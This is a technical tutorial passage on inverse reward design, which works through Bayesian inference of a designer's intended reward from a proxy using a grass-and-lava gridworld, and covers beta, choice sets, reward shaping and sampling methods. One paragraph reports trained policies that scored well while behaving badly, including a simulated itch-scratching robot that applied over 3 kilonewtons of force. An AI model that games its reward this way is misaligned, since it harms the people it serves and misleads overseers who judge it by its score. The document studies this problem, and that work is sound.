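The posterior averages are −2.68 for grass and 0 for lava, almost exactly the weights Alice wrote. A robot that kept only these averages would have gained very little from the inference. The full posterior also measures how far to trust each weight, and the lava weight is now almost nine times as uncertain as the grass weight.

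With the soft agent, the probability of −3 is slightly lower, at 0.865. A soft robot whose proxy ignores grass still takes route B about 12% of the time, so the two kinds of proxy lead to more similar behaviour. Alice's choice between them is therefore weaker evidence.

### What the normaliser does

Without the normaliser, the robot would learn nothing about grass. Route B crosses no grass, so it totals −6 whether or not Alice minds grass. The numerators are therefore equal, and the probability that she minds grass stays at 0.5. The evidence comes from the normaliser, which compares route B with route A. A total of −6 is the best available if Alice minds grass, but 2 points below the best if she doesn't.

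Leaving out the normaliser can also make the robot draw conclusions without evidence. Suppose that both routes pass through the same doorway, and that the true weight of the doorway is either −10 or +10. The higher weight adds 20 points to every trajectory, which makes the numerator $e^{20}$ times larger, a factor of about 485 million. The robot would become almost certain that Alice likes doorways, although the doorway gave her no reason to prefer one proxy to another. With the normaliser included, the same factor appears in the denominator and cancels.

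Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1: adding a constant vector $\phi_0$ to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. The proof has two steps.

The shift does not affect the robot's behaviour. Under any proxy $\tilde w$, it adds the same amount, $\tilde w^\top \phi_0$, to every trajectory's reward, so the best route remains the best. For the soft agent, it multiplies each trajectory's unnormalised probability by $\exp(\tilde w^\top\phi_0)$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The average feature totals do change, from $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ to $\tilde\phi(\tilde w) + \phi_0$.

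Putting the shifted totals into the designer model gives

$$\frac{\exp\big(\beta w^\top (\tilde\phi(\tilde w)+\phi_0)\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta w^\top (\tilde\phi(w')+\phi_0)\big)} = \frac{\exp(\beta w^\top\phi_0)\,\exp\big(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\exp(\beta w^\top\phi_0)\,\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi(w')\big)}.$$

The factor $\exp(\beta w^\top\phi_0)$ does not depend on the proxy, so it comes out of the sum and cancels. Each candidate's likelihood is therefore unchanged, and so is the posterior.

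The constant added to each trajectory's total has to be the same. Adding 1 to the grass count of every cell would add 4 to route A and 6 to route B, which changes the comparison between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving all trajectories the same number of steps.

The sum is trivial with six proxies, but the agent has to approximate it when there is a continuous range of them, each requiring its own planning problem to be solved.

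### The parallel with conversation

Models of how listeners interpret speech have the same structure. They start with a literal listener, who takes words at face value. A speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a *pragmatic* listener works backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant. In Alice's case, the literal listener is a robot that simply maximises its proxy, Alice is the speaker, and the six proxies are her vocabulary. Jeon and colleagues show that applying their general form of the designer model to language gives the *rational speech acts* model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning. Their example is the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey it, but somebody who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so.

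The normaliser accounts for the proxies the designer could have chosen but didn't. Alice could have left grass at zero, and a designer with nothing against grass would probably have done so because it saves two steps, so her penalty is evidence that she dislikes grass. Omitting a penalty is evidence only if including it would have made a difference in training. A lava penalty would have changed nothing on the training map, so its absence is not evidence about whether Alice minds lava.

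*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats speakers as reward designers. In its simulations, a speaker knows which mushrooms are tasty and which are toxic, and guides a forager who doesn't. The speaker can name a mushroom to pick or give the value of a feature, as in "spotted is worth +2". Speakers who considered only the current patch often exaggerated the values, because a false description can still lead the forager to the right mushroom there. These exaggerated descriptions closely resemble proxy rewards, since they work in the patch the speaker has in mind but may be wrong elsewhere. Speakers who also cared about later patches preferred true descriptions. A listener who knew how far ahead the speaker was thinking could allow for the exaggeration, and earned more reward in later patches than one who took the words literally.

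### Choosing beta, and the danger of setting it too high

The grass result depends heavily on beta.

| Beta | Chance that a designer indifferent to grass writes a proxy leading to B | Posterior probability that grass is −3 | Standard deviation of the grass weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.571 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.766 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.892 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.40 |
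| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.02 |

The second column shows how often a designer who doesn't mind the robot crossing the grass would still send it round the lawn, losing 2 points. Readers can use this to judge beta without thinking about exponentials. Someone who thinks it would happen about one time in eight would choose a beta close to 1. The right beta depends on the units of reward, since beta multiplies the reward.

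Suppose that Alice does not mind grass and wrote −3 by mistake. With beta at 0.1, the true weight of 0 has a posterior probability of 43%. With beta at 1 the probability is 11%, and at 5 it is about 1 in 22,000. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove more generally that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. Setting beta too low does less damage. If the person chose perfectly, no candidate has a higher likelihood than the true reward at any beta, although the posterior may be wider than it needs to be. They therefore advise erring on the low side. *Active Inverse Reward Design* describes the same trade-off, saying that a low value is inefficient and a high one can lead to overfitting.

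Ghosal and colleagues tested this on demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, not on proxy rewards, though the proofs cover any choice of this exponential form. They estimated beta by giving a person a known reward, observing the person's choices, and taking the value of beta that made those choices most probable. In simulations with very noisy people, the fitted value did much better than a default of 1. With seven human users, it improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which were difficult to give through the interface, and did no harm with comparisons, which were easy. The equivalent for IRD would be to give designers a reward, ask them to write proxies for it, and measure how often the proxies fail to capture it. That may be hard, because it is not easy to keep somebody else's reward function in mind.

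If beta is too high, the posterior becomes nearly certain after a single proxy. A later sign is that the designer writes another proxy that is almost impossible under the remaining candidates.

### Which proxies the designer could have written

The posterior also depends on the set of available proxies, which is harder to pin down than a single number like beta. Suppose that Alice could also have set the grass weight to −6, with the candidates for the true reward unchanged. There are now nine proxies, and six of them lead to route B. A designer who minds grass spreads her choices over twice as many good proxies, so the probability that she writes the observed one falls from 0.327 to 0.165. For a designer who doesn't mind grass, it only falls from 0.040 to 0.036, because most of her choices already went to proxies that lead to A. The posterior probability that the true grass weight is −3 drops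 from 0.892 to 0.823. This is a little uncomfortable, because the new proxies behave exactly like ones already on the list, so the answer depends partly on how many ways there are to write the same behaviour.

A robot that is wrong about which options a person considered can reach much worse conclusions. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one the shopper notices. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

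The same can happen to a competent designer. Suppose Alice minds grass but her software has no grass detector, so every function she can write leaves grass at 0. After she writes one, a robot that assumes she chose from all six proxies puts the probability that she minds grass at 0.02. Her real options all led to the same route, so the correct probability is 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues ran experiments with simulated demonstrations on grids containing lava. Some wrong assumptions about which options the person had considered made no difference on average, while others led the robot to favour the opposite of the true reward. In one case, the simulated person only considered routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route that touched lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava, so it drew badly wrong conclusions.

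If a person makes a choice that isn't on the robot's list, the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on some safe behaviour. That check would miss the case of the absent grass detector, because the proxy Alice wrote is on the list. Somebody would have to show her the list and ask whether she could have written the other proxies on it.

Automated reward design makes this part easier. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on each version, and revises the code based on the results. In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a robot arm. The resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, and the system kept the best function. The rejected functions and the behaviour they led to are on record, so an agent would not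 have to guess which other functions the system could have chosen in that round.

### Mistakes that all lean the same way

The designer model treats mistakes as random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but real mistakes can follow a pattern. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 reinforcement learning experts write rewards for a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, in which the agent has to avoid hunger but cannot eat while thirsty.

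Most participants (83%) ranked the situations from best to worst and gave them numbers to match. This method can fail because an agent adds up its rewards over time. One expert gave 0.3 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Under the designer model, the easiest explanation for this proxy is a true reward that values drinking. Evidence from a second designer might not help, because that designer may well make the same mistake.

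Booth and colleagues note that the experiment also gave some support to IRD. They checked each final reward function against every placement of the food and water. Of the 30 functions, 25 worked with the food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked with them in opposite corners.

Fitting beta can compensate for some biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who attended only to the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic. With demonstrations, a fitted beta lowered the regret for the first two groups but made no difference for the optimists. It also often did much worse than an exact model of the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) likewise finds that using the standard noisy model for people with a particular bias does far more harm than the bias itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a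 better one is too far off to notice. Under the noisy model, this choice implies that the two rewards are about equally good. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying beta across people's comparisons of language model outputs, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

The known-reward test can reveal a systematic error, because the designer's proxies will miss in the same direction each time. The fitted beta may also vary a lot between known rewards, as it did for the simulated optimists, which suggests that a single number describes the mistakes poorly. But a steady beta doesn't guarantee that the model is right, since beta hardly varied for extremely short-sighted people and the inference still did worse than with the right model.

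Automated designers have biases too. The systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* commonly keep the reward function whose policy scores highest, but the score can be wrong. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. An agent that assumed such a system was choosing by the true reward would infer that the patient didn't mind the force. The remedy here is for people to look at the behaviour itself and measure anything that video doesn't show, such as force.

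### Rewards written to speed up learning

Designers often add rewards only to help the agent learn, which is called *reward shaping*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found it in 13 of 19 publications on learning to drive. Examples include rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and for not changing lanes. These are hints about how to drive well, and they can be wrong, for example when a car should move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, 97% of the experts shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task without shaping.

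If shaping terms add the same total to every route, the robot's best route stays the same, and so does the likelihood. Such terms therefore don't affect IRD's inference, which is an advantage over taking the weights literally.

The inference goes wrong when shaping changes the best route. Suppose Alice does not mind grass, but her robot kept wandering onto the lawn early in training, so she added a penalty of 3 to keep it near the path. She is content to lose the two steps to the detour. The robot still assigns probability 0.892 to her minding grass, because the model allows only two explanations for the detour: she minds grass, or she made an occasional slip.

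Shaping also casts doubt on the agent model, because a designer who tunes a reward by trial and error has usually watched a particular learning algorithm, not an ideal planner. Booth and colleagues found that training on one of their reward functions gave a score of 232,055 on the true task with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 experts they could assess, 15 had passed over a reward function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted. If the agent computes what a perfect planner would do with the proxy, it may infer that the designer chose behaviour she never saw.

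Running the proxy through the agent model and comparing the result with recordings from training would expose this mismatch. It would not catch Alice's grass penalty, since the robot did go round the lawn. To catch that penalty, Knox and colleagues suggest asking whether each term measures an outcome somebody wants or encourages a way of getting it. They also advise designers to write the shaping terms separately from the true reward, which would let an agent leave those terms out of the proxy.

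### A wrong record of what the designer tested

IRD depends on knowing the training environment, because a lava weight of 0 is evidence about lava only if Alice tested the robot near lava. A mistake in the record of where she tested it can therefore change the conclusion completely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes instead that the proxy does not depend on the environment once the true reward is fixed, so a lava weight of 0 could be evidence about lava wherever she tested the robot.

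Suppose the robot's records wrongly list a second training map. On that map, one route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, and another takes 6 steps and avoids it. Alice's proxy sends the robot across the lava. If she had tested both maps and judged her proxies by the sum of the two totals, this would be strong evidence that lava is harmless. With beta at 1, the robot's probability that lava is −10 falls from 1/3 to about 1 in 2,900. The average lava weight rises from 0 to about +5, and the standard deviation falls from 8.16 to 5.0. The robot is now more confident and more inclined to cross lava because of a map that Alice never looked at. This could easily happen if a project's files contain dozens of maps and the designer only watched the robot on a few.

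The opposite error is usually milder. If Alice did test the robot near lava but the record leaves that map out, the robot misses some evidence and stays as uncertain as it was under its prior.

Sumers and colleagues found a similar problem in their mushroom simulations. When the speaker considered only the patch in view but the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener inferred too much from the speaker's words and did worse than a listener who took them literally. They fixed this by having the listener infer the speaker's horizon along with the rewards, which made its conclusions more cautious and prevented the drop in performance.

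The same remedy works for Alice's robot. If it treats the record with the second map and the record without it as equally likely a priori, the probability that lava is −10 falls only to 0.17. A more direct check is to replay the proxy on every map in the record and show Alice the results. If the robot drives over lava on one of the maps and she has never seen it do so before, that map should be removed from the record.

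## Computing the posterior when it cannot be summed exactly

With six available proxies, the normaliser was a sum of six terms. A designer who sets 20 weights on a continuous scale has infinitely many proxies to choose from, so the sum becomes an integral that the robot can only approximate. The robot must solve a separate planning problem for each proxy it includes in the approximation, and it needs a new normaliser for every candidate true reward.

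Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, call a posterior like this *doubly intractable*. Even in ordinary problems, sampling methods would need infinitely many steps to be exact, and here each step also requires an infeasible calculation.

The behaviour a proxy produces in training doesn't depend on what the designer wanted, so the robot can plan once for each proxy, store the feature totals, and reuse them for every candidate intended reward. With 1,000 proxies and a million candidates, this takes 1,000 planning problems instead of a billion. The remaining billion operations are only dot products.

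### A finite list of candidates

The simplest method replaces the continuous space of true rewards with a long list of candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* plans for every available proxy in advance and stores a sample of the resulting trajectories. For each candidate, it then scores the stored trajectories, sums the exponentials to get the normaliser, and multiplies the likelihood by the prior. The posterior is exact for the candidates on the list.

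The amount of computation depends mostly on how many proxies the designer could have written. Most of the experiments in *Active Inverse Reward Design* used a million candidates, but in each round the simulated designer chose from a small set of proxies. With five proxies in the set, the normalisers for all the candidates require five million terms. In the comparison where every candidate was also an available proxy, the paper reduced the number of candidates to 10,000, which still requires 100 million terms. A million candidates and a million proxies would require a trillion terms and a million planning problems.

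A list without wide gaps soon becomes too long, since ten values for each of 20 weights would already give $10^{20}$ candidates.

### Estimating the normaliser from sampled proxies

If there are too many proxies to list, the robot can draw $N$ of them at random and use their average in place of the full integral. Ratner and colleagues do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that it helped to add a term for the candidate itself:

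$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \phi_w\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i\big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the feature totals from acting on sampled proxy $i$, and $\phi_w$ holds those from acting on the candidate $w$. The formula in their paper has no exponential on the candidate's own term, even in the October 2020 revision. This is almost certainly a slip, because in the grass example the term would be −6 instead of $e^{-6}$, which would make the normaliser negative.

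The own term helps because acting on $w$ produces the best behaviour that $w$ allows, so this term may be the largest in the integral, and a random sample can easily miss it. For example, if the robot draws two of Alice's six proxies, with replacement, and both lead across the lawn by route A, it estimates that a designer who minds grass would write Alice's proxy with probability 9.1 instead of the correct 0.327. Adding the own term keeps the estimated likelihood from exceeding one.

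Computing $\phi_w$ requires solving a new planning problem for every candidate. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, found that this slowed inference a great deal. They used a substitute that needs less computation, which scores the observed proxy's behaviour under the candidate and adds that score to the sum. The table compares the three versions in the grass example with beta at 1. The exact posterior probability that grass is −3 is 0.892.

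| Routes of the two sampled proxies | Chance of drawing them | No added term | Candidate's own term | Observed proxy's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both round the lawn | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Both across the lawn | 1/4 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The substitute also keeps the likelihood below one, but it can add only one route to the sample, the one the observed proxy produces. If the robot reuses one fixed sample, it is in effect assuming that the designer could have written only those proxies. If none of them produces a route across the lawn, the robot learns nothing from Alice's choice to go round it.

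*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) studies the same problem in learning from demonstrations. In its small test case, a person shows a robot the angle at which to hold a cup, and the robot decides between two candidate rewards. The first gives every angle a reward of −5 or less, and the second gives every angle more than −1.6. A robot that ignores the normaliser therefore favours the second candidate whatever angle the person shows it. Sampling did better, and its error approached zero as the sample grew.

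Their other option was to replace the normaliser with its largest term, which becomes accurate as beta goes to infinity. In IRD the largest term is the one for the candidate itself. Using only that term for Alice's proxy gives 0.88, which is close to the exact answer. This method doesn't require sampling any proxies, but it does require planning for each candidate.

### Summing over trajectories instead

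Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried avoiding the integral over proxies altogether. They compare the proxy's behaviour with all the trajectories the robot could have taken:

$$\hat P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \left(\frac{\exp\big(w^\top\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood of one demonstration in *maximum entropy* IRL, a standard method in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Raising it to the power beta treats the proxy as if the designer had given beta demonstrations with these average feature totals. Beta can therefore also be interpreted as the number of demonstrations, so a more reliable designer counts as having given more of them.

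In a small gridworld, the robot can compute the integral over trajectories by working backwards through the time steps, which takes about as much work as solving one planning problem. It has to repeat this for each candidate reward, but it doesn't need to sample proxies.

With beta at 1, this method gives exactly 0.892 for Alice's original six proxies, because three of them lead to each route. If she could also have set grass to −6, the designer model's answer would fall to 0.823, while the trajectory version's would stay at 0.892. The trajectory version doesn't depend on how many proxies produce the same behaviour, which may be an advantage. However, it assumes that the designer could have obtained any trajectory. If Alice had no grass detector, she could not have sent the robot round the lawn, and the trajectory version would wrongly imply that she didn't mind grass.

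### Metropolis sampling

The Metropolis algorithm explores a continuous space of candidates without listing them. It starts at one candidate, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects the change according to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Over a long run, the time it spends near each candidate is proportional to that candidate's posterior probability. The ratio still contains the normalisers of both candidates, so Ratner and colleagues combined the algorithm with a sampled normaliser. With the candidate's own term included, the procedure is:

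```
Inputs: observed proxy, training environment, prior P, beta,
        number of sampled proxies N, number of steps T

Plan with the observed proxy and store its feature totals f_obs
For i = 1 to N:
    Draw an available proxy at random
    Plan with it and store its feature totals f[i]

Function score(w):
    Plan with w to get its feature totals f_own
    Z = exp(beta * w·f_own) + sum over i of exp(beta * w·f[i])
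    Return log P(w) + beta * w·f_obs - log Z

Choose a starting candidate w
For t = 1 to T:
    w_new = w + a small random step, equally likely in opposite directions
    Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1
    If log u < score(w_new) - score(w):
        w = w_new
    Record w

Discard the early records and return the rest
```

The program should store the current candidate's score so that it computes only one new score per step. It then solves $N+2$ planning problems at the start, including one for the starting candidate, and one more at each step. The initial problems can be solved in parallel, but a single chain must finish each step before starting the next. He and Dragan could plan 2.57 trajectories per second one at a time in their driving simulator, or about 158 per second in batches of 500. At those speeds, planning for 1,000 sampled proxies takes about six seconds in batches, but 10,000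 steps with the own term take over an hour. The steps need no planning if the own term is left out.

Small steps are a particular problem for features missing from training. A random walk needs roughly $(\text{width}/\text{step})^2$ steps to cross a distribution. With steps of 0.1, that is about 100 steps for a grass weight with a standard deviation of 1, but 2,500 for a lava weight with a standard deviation of 5. A chain that stops too early will make the robot look more certain about lava than it should be. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the lava weight's posterior equals its prior, so the robot can draw it directly from the prior and leave it out of the chain.

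### The exchange algorithm

The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues removes the normaliser from the Metropolis ratio without estimating it separately. In IRD, each step would work like this:

1. Propose a new candidate $w'$ near the current candidate $w$.
2. Simulate a designer who wants $w'$, and draw the proxy $x$ that this designer would write.
3. Accept $w'$ with probability $\min(1, a)$, where

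$$a = \frac{P(w')}{P(w)}\,\exp\Big(\beta\,(w'-w)^\top\big(\tilde\phi(\tilde w)-\tilde\phi(x)\big)\Big).$$

This form assumes that the proposal is symmetric, as in the pseudocode. Both normalisers have cancelled. They cancel because the simulated proxy provides an unbiased estimate of their ratio from a single draw:

$$\frac{Z(w)}{Z(w')} \approx \frac{\exp\big(\beta w^\top\tilde\phi(x)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta w'^\top\tilde\phi(x)\big)}.$$

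A noisy estimate would normally distort the posterior, but Murray and colleagues prove that this one leaves it exactly right.

In the grass example, suppose the current grass weight is 0 and the robot proposes −3. The exponent is zero if the simulated designer's proxy leads round the lawn, as Alice's does, and positive if it leads across the lawn, so the robot always accepts. When the robot proposes a move from −3 back to 0, the simulated designer usually writes a proxy that leads across the lawn, and the robot then accepts with probability $e^{-6}$. Overall, it accepts 12.1% of these moves back. The chain therefore spends $1/(1+0.121) = 0.892$ of its time at −3.

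The difficult part is drawing the simulated proxy. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) states the general condition that one must be able to generate synthetic data from the likelihood at any parameter value. For IRD, this means drawing proxies from the designer model for any candidate reward. The robot can do this easily if the available proxies form a short list, but then it could also sum the normaliser directly.

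For a large set of proxies, rejection sampling would work. The robot first plans with $w'$ to find the highest possible total. It then draws a proxy at random, plans with it, and accepts it with probability $\exp(-\beta \times \text{loss})$, where the loss is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of that total. It repeats this until it accepts one. In Alice's example, this takes about two tries. If only one random proxy in a thousand led to decent behaviour, each step of the chain could require solving about a thousand planning problems.

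The usual alternative is to draw the simulated data approximately. *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) describes taking the final state of a long Markov chain as the draw. *Double Metropolis–Hastings* runs the inner chain for a fixed number of steps, and *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2017) found it simpler to implement and more computationally efficient than the other algorithms it compared. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* applies double Metropolis–Hastings to demonstrations, with an inner chain that generates trajectories. In simulations and user studies, it inferred people's rewards more accurately than methods that ignored, sampled or maximised the normaliser. For IRD, the inner chain would have to move between proxies and solve a planning problem at each move, and the result would no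 longer be exact.

Noise from the single draw can also slow the outer chain. Murray and colleagues measured this in a problem with a known normaliser, where the exchange algorithm rejected some proposals that an exact method would always accept. But with small steps, its acceptance rate rapidly approached the exact method's as they added intermediate distributions between the two parameter values. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) warns that the algorithm may still explore slowly in models of many interacting variables.

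### Particle filters for a sequence of proxies

Designers often revise a reward after seeing the robot fail somewhere new. He and Dragan update the posterior after each revision with a *particle filter*, which represents the posterior as a collection of candidate rewards called particles. When a new proxy arrives, the robot weights each particle by the likelihood of the proxy given that particle, then draws a new collection in proportion to the weights, so it doesn't have to start again from the prior.

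They used 500 particles. Besides updating the posterior, their system chose which environment to show the designer next, and to do so it planned for every particle in each of 64 possible environments. These 32,000 planning problems took about four minutes in batches and would have taken about three and a half hours one trajectory at a time.

This method's weakness is that resampling only copies existing candidates. If each new proxy rules out nine tenths of the particles, two proxies reduce 500 distinct candidates to about five, and so leave only about five distinct lava weights, even though neither proxy provided any information about lava. This loss is especially dangerous for a planner that prepares for the worst candidate, since that candidate may have disappeared by chance. Running a few Metropolis steps on each particle after resampling restores some variety, provided the steps use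 all the proxies so far.

A particle filter also can't continue as before if the designer adds a feature, because the old particles have no weight for it. In that case, He and Dragan use Markov chain sampling to infer the enlarged set of weights from all the earlier proxies.

### How far the methods scale

The experiments on inferring rewards from proxies used fairly small problems: gridworlds, choices between flights, a simulated robot arm, and a driving task with six reward features. Bayesian IRL has been applied to larger problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) presents a method that learns from demonstrations in Lunar Lander, a highway driving simulator, and two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. In the Atari games it works from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done.

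It gains speed in two ways. *Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation: the program adjusts the parameters of a manageable distribution, here a Gaussian one, until it is close to the posterior. The program also represents uncertainty about *Q-values* instead of representing it directly about rewards. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going back takes one step:

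$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The approximation worked well in 100 random gridworlds, where ValueWalk, a slower sampling method, served as the reference. The Q-value method's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk. The figure for AVRIL, an earlier variational method, was 52.1% because it was badly overconfident. The Q-value method was weaker in the tails, which matter most for a robot that has to avoid hazards such as lava. To test this, a policy was planned for the worst 10% of each method's own posterior. In the worst 10% of cases under the ValueWalk posterior, the Q-value method's policy scored 49.7 on average and ValueWalk's scored 62.1.

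Using this method for a proxy would require a different likelihood. A demonstration gives a likelihood for each action, with a normaliser that covers only the actions available in that state. The quickest adaptation, which follows the trajectory approximation, is to run the proxy in the training environment, record what the robot does, and treat the recordings as demonstrations. Beta should determine how much they count in total. A thousand recordings of the same proxy are evidence of only one choice by the designer, so counting each one in full would make the posterior far too narrow. As with demonstrations, the comparison with the prior should include states from outside the training environment.

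Keeping the original designer model may be easier in one respect. The robot plans for proxies, not for candidate rewards, so it could cache the proxies' trajectories and score them with any reward function, including a neural network. For a linear reward without the own term, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\beta\Big(\tilde\phi(\tilde w) - \sum_i p_i(w)\,\phi_i\Big), \qquad p_i(w) = \frac{\exp(\beta w^\top\phi_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta w^\top\phi_j)}.$$

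The gradient compares the behaviour of the observed proxy with what a designer who wanted $w$ would produce on average. Once the trajectories are stored, computing this gradient needs no planning, so variational inference could use it directly, as could a gradient-based sampler such as the one in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which infers rewards from the behaviour of groups.

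Building the cache would take the most computation. For an Atari game, each sampled proxy might require training a separate policy by reinforcement learning, so a thousand proxies would require a thousand training runs. He and Dragan consider it intractable to naively run reinforcement learning inside the inference loop, and they leave open how to combine reinforcement learning and inference efficiently.

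### Checking the computation

Several chains started from very different candidates should end with similar averages and spreads for every weight. If the differences between chains are much larger than the variation within each chain, the chains need to run longer. But chains that share the same sampled proxies can all converge to the same wrong answer, so at least some should use a fresh sample.

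It also helps to repeat the calculation with more proxies. In the grass example without an added term, 20 sampled proxies give a posterior probability between 0.81 and 0.95 in about 96% of runs. With 200, the range narrows to 0.87 to 0.91. This is an easy case because half of Alice's proxies lead to each route. If only one proxy in a thousand leads to the best behaviour, a sample of 1,000 contains no such proxy 37% of the time. Missing the best behaviour matters more as beta rises, because that behaviour then accounts for more of the normaliser.

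Testing a program on a small problem with an exact answer can reveal errors in the code as well as in the approximation. In the six-proxy example, any correct program should return 0.892 for the grass weight if it uses the exact normaliser and runs long enough. The lava weight provides a similar check in problems of any size, because its posterior must match its prior if the prior treats the weights as independent. A narrower posterior means that the program has added information that the data do not contain or has not sampled enough.

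Finally, the programmer can draw a true reward from the prior, simulate a designer who writes a proxy for it, and run the inference on that proxy. Over many repetitions, the 90% intervals should contain the true weights about 90% of the time. A program can pass this test and still be wrong about real designers, because the simulated ones follow the designer model exactly.

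## Finding the states whose reward cannot be trusted

The posterior describes uncertainty about weights, but to choose a route the robot needs the uncertainty about the reward of each state it might visit. It can estimate this by computing each state's reward under many samples from the posterior and measuring how much the results vary. For linear rewards there is also an exact formula.

### The variance of a state's reward

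Let $\mu$ be the posterior mean of the weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries show how pairs of weights vary together. The reward of a state $s$ differs from its average by $(w-\mu)^\top\phi(s)$. Squaring this and averaging over the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(s)] = \phi(s)^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[(w-\mu)(w-\mu)^\top\big]\,\phi(s) = \phi(s)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(s).$$

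In the posterior worked out by hand, the grass and lava weights were independent, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 8.16. The reward therefore has a variance of 0.87 in a grass cell and 66.7 in a lava cell.

The same formula works for a trajectory if $\phi$ is the sum of the features along it. The reward of a route over two lava cells has a standard deviation of 16.3, twice that of one cell, because the same unknown weight sets the reward of both. Adding the two cells' variances would be right if they were unrelated terrains, but here it gives a standard deviation of only 11.5, which is too low.

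### Choosing a reference point

Suppose Alice's software stores the lava feature as −1 on ordinary ground and 0 on lava, instead of 0 and 1. If all trajectories have the same number of steps, this changes neither the posterior nor the best route under any candidate. But the formula now gives a standard deviation of 8.16 for dirt, 8.22 for grass and 0 for lava, so a robot that avoided uncertain states would head for the lava.

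The formula goes wrong because rewards matter only by comparison, and the zero of a feature is arbitrary. The remedy is to measure each state against reference features $\phi_0$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(s)-r_0] = \big(\phi(s)-\phi_0\big)^\top \Sigma\, \big(\phi(s)-\phi_0\big).$$

Shifting a feature's zero point now changes both terms equally, so the change cancels. With a dirt cell as the reference, the standard deviations are 0 for dirt, 0.93 for grass and 8.16 for lava under either encoding.

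Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe three reference points. In each case, the robot subtracts a number from the reward under each sampled candidate before comparing candidates.

| Reference point | What the robot subtracts | What a cautious robot does by default |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The reward of the state it starts in | Stays where it is, or tries to |
| Average training features | The reward of the features that the proxy's behaviour collected in training | Tries to collect similar features again |
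| Log-normaliser | The logarithm of the summed exponentials of all trajectories' rewards | Takes a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate |

When the starting state is the reference, staying put is worth zero under every candidate, so it has no spread. Staying put is a sensible default on a lawn but a poor one for a car on a motorway. The spreads also depend on where the robot starts. If it starts on lava, lava has no spread and dirt has a standard deviation of 8.16.

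Average training features avoid this problem because they come from terrain the designer checked. They worked best as the reference in the paper's preliminary trials, probably because the test maps usually contained a route similar to the training ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

The log-normaliser for a candidate $w_i$ is

$$c_i = \log\int \exp\big(w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi.$$

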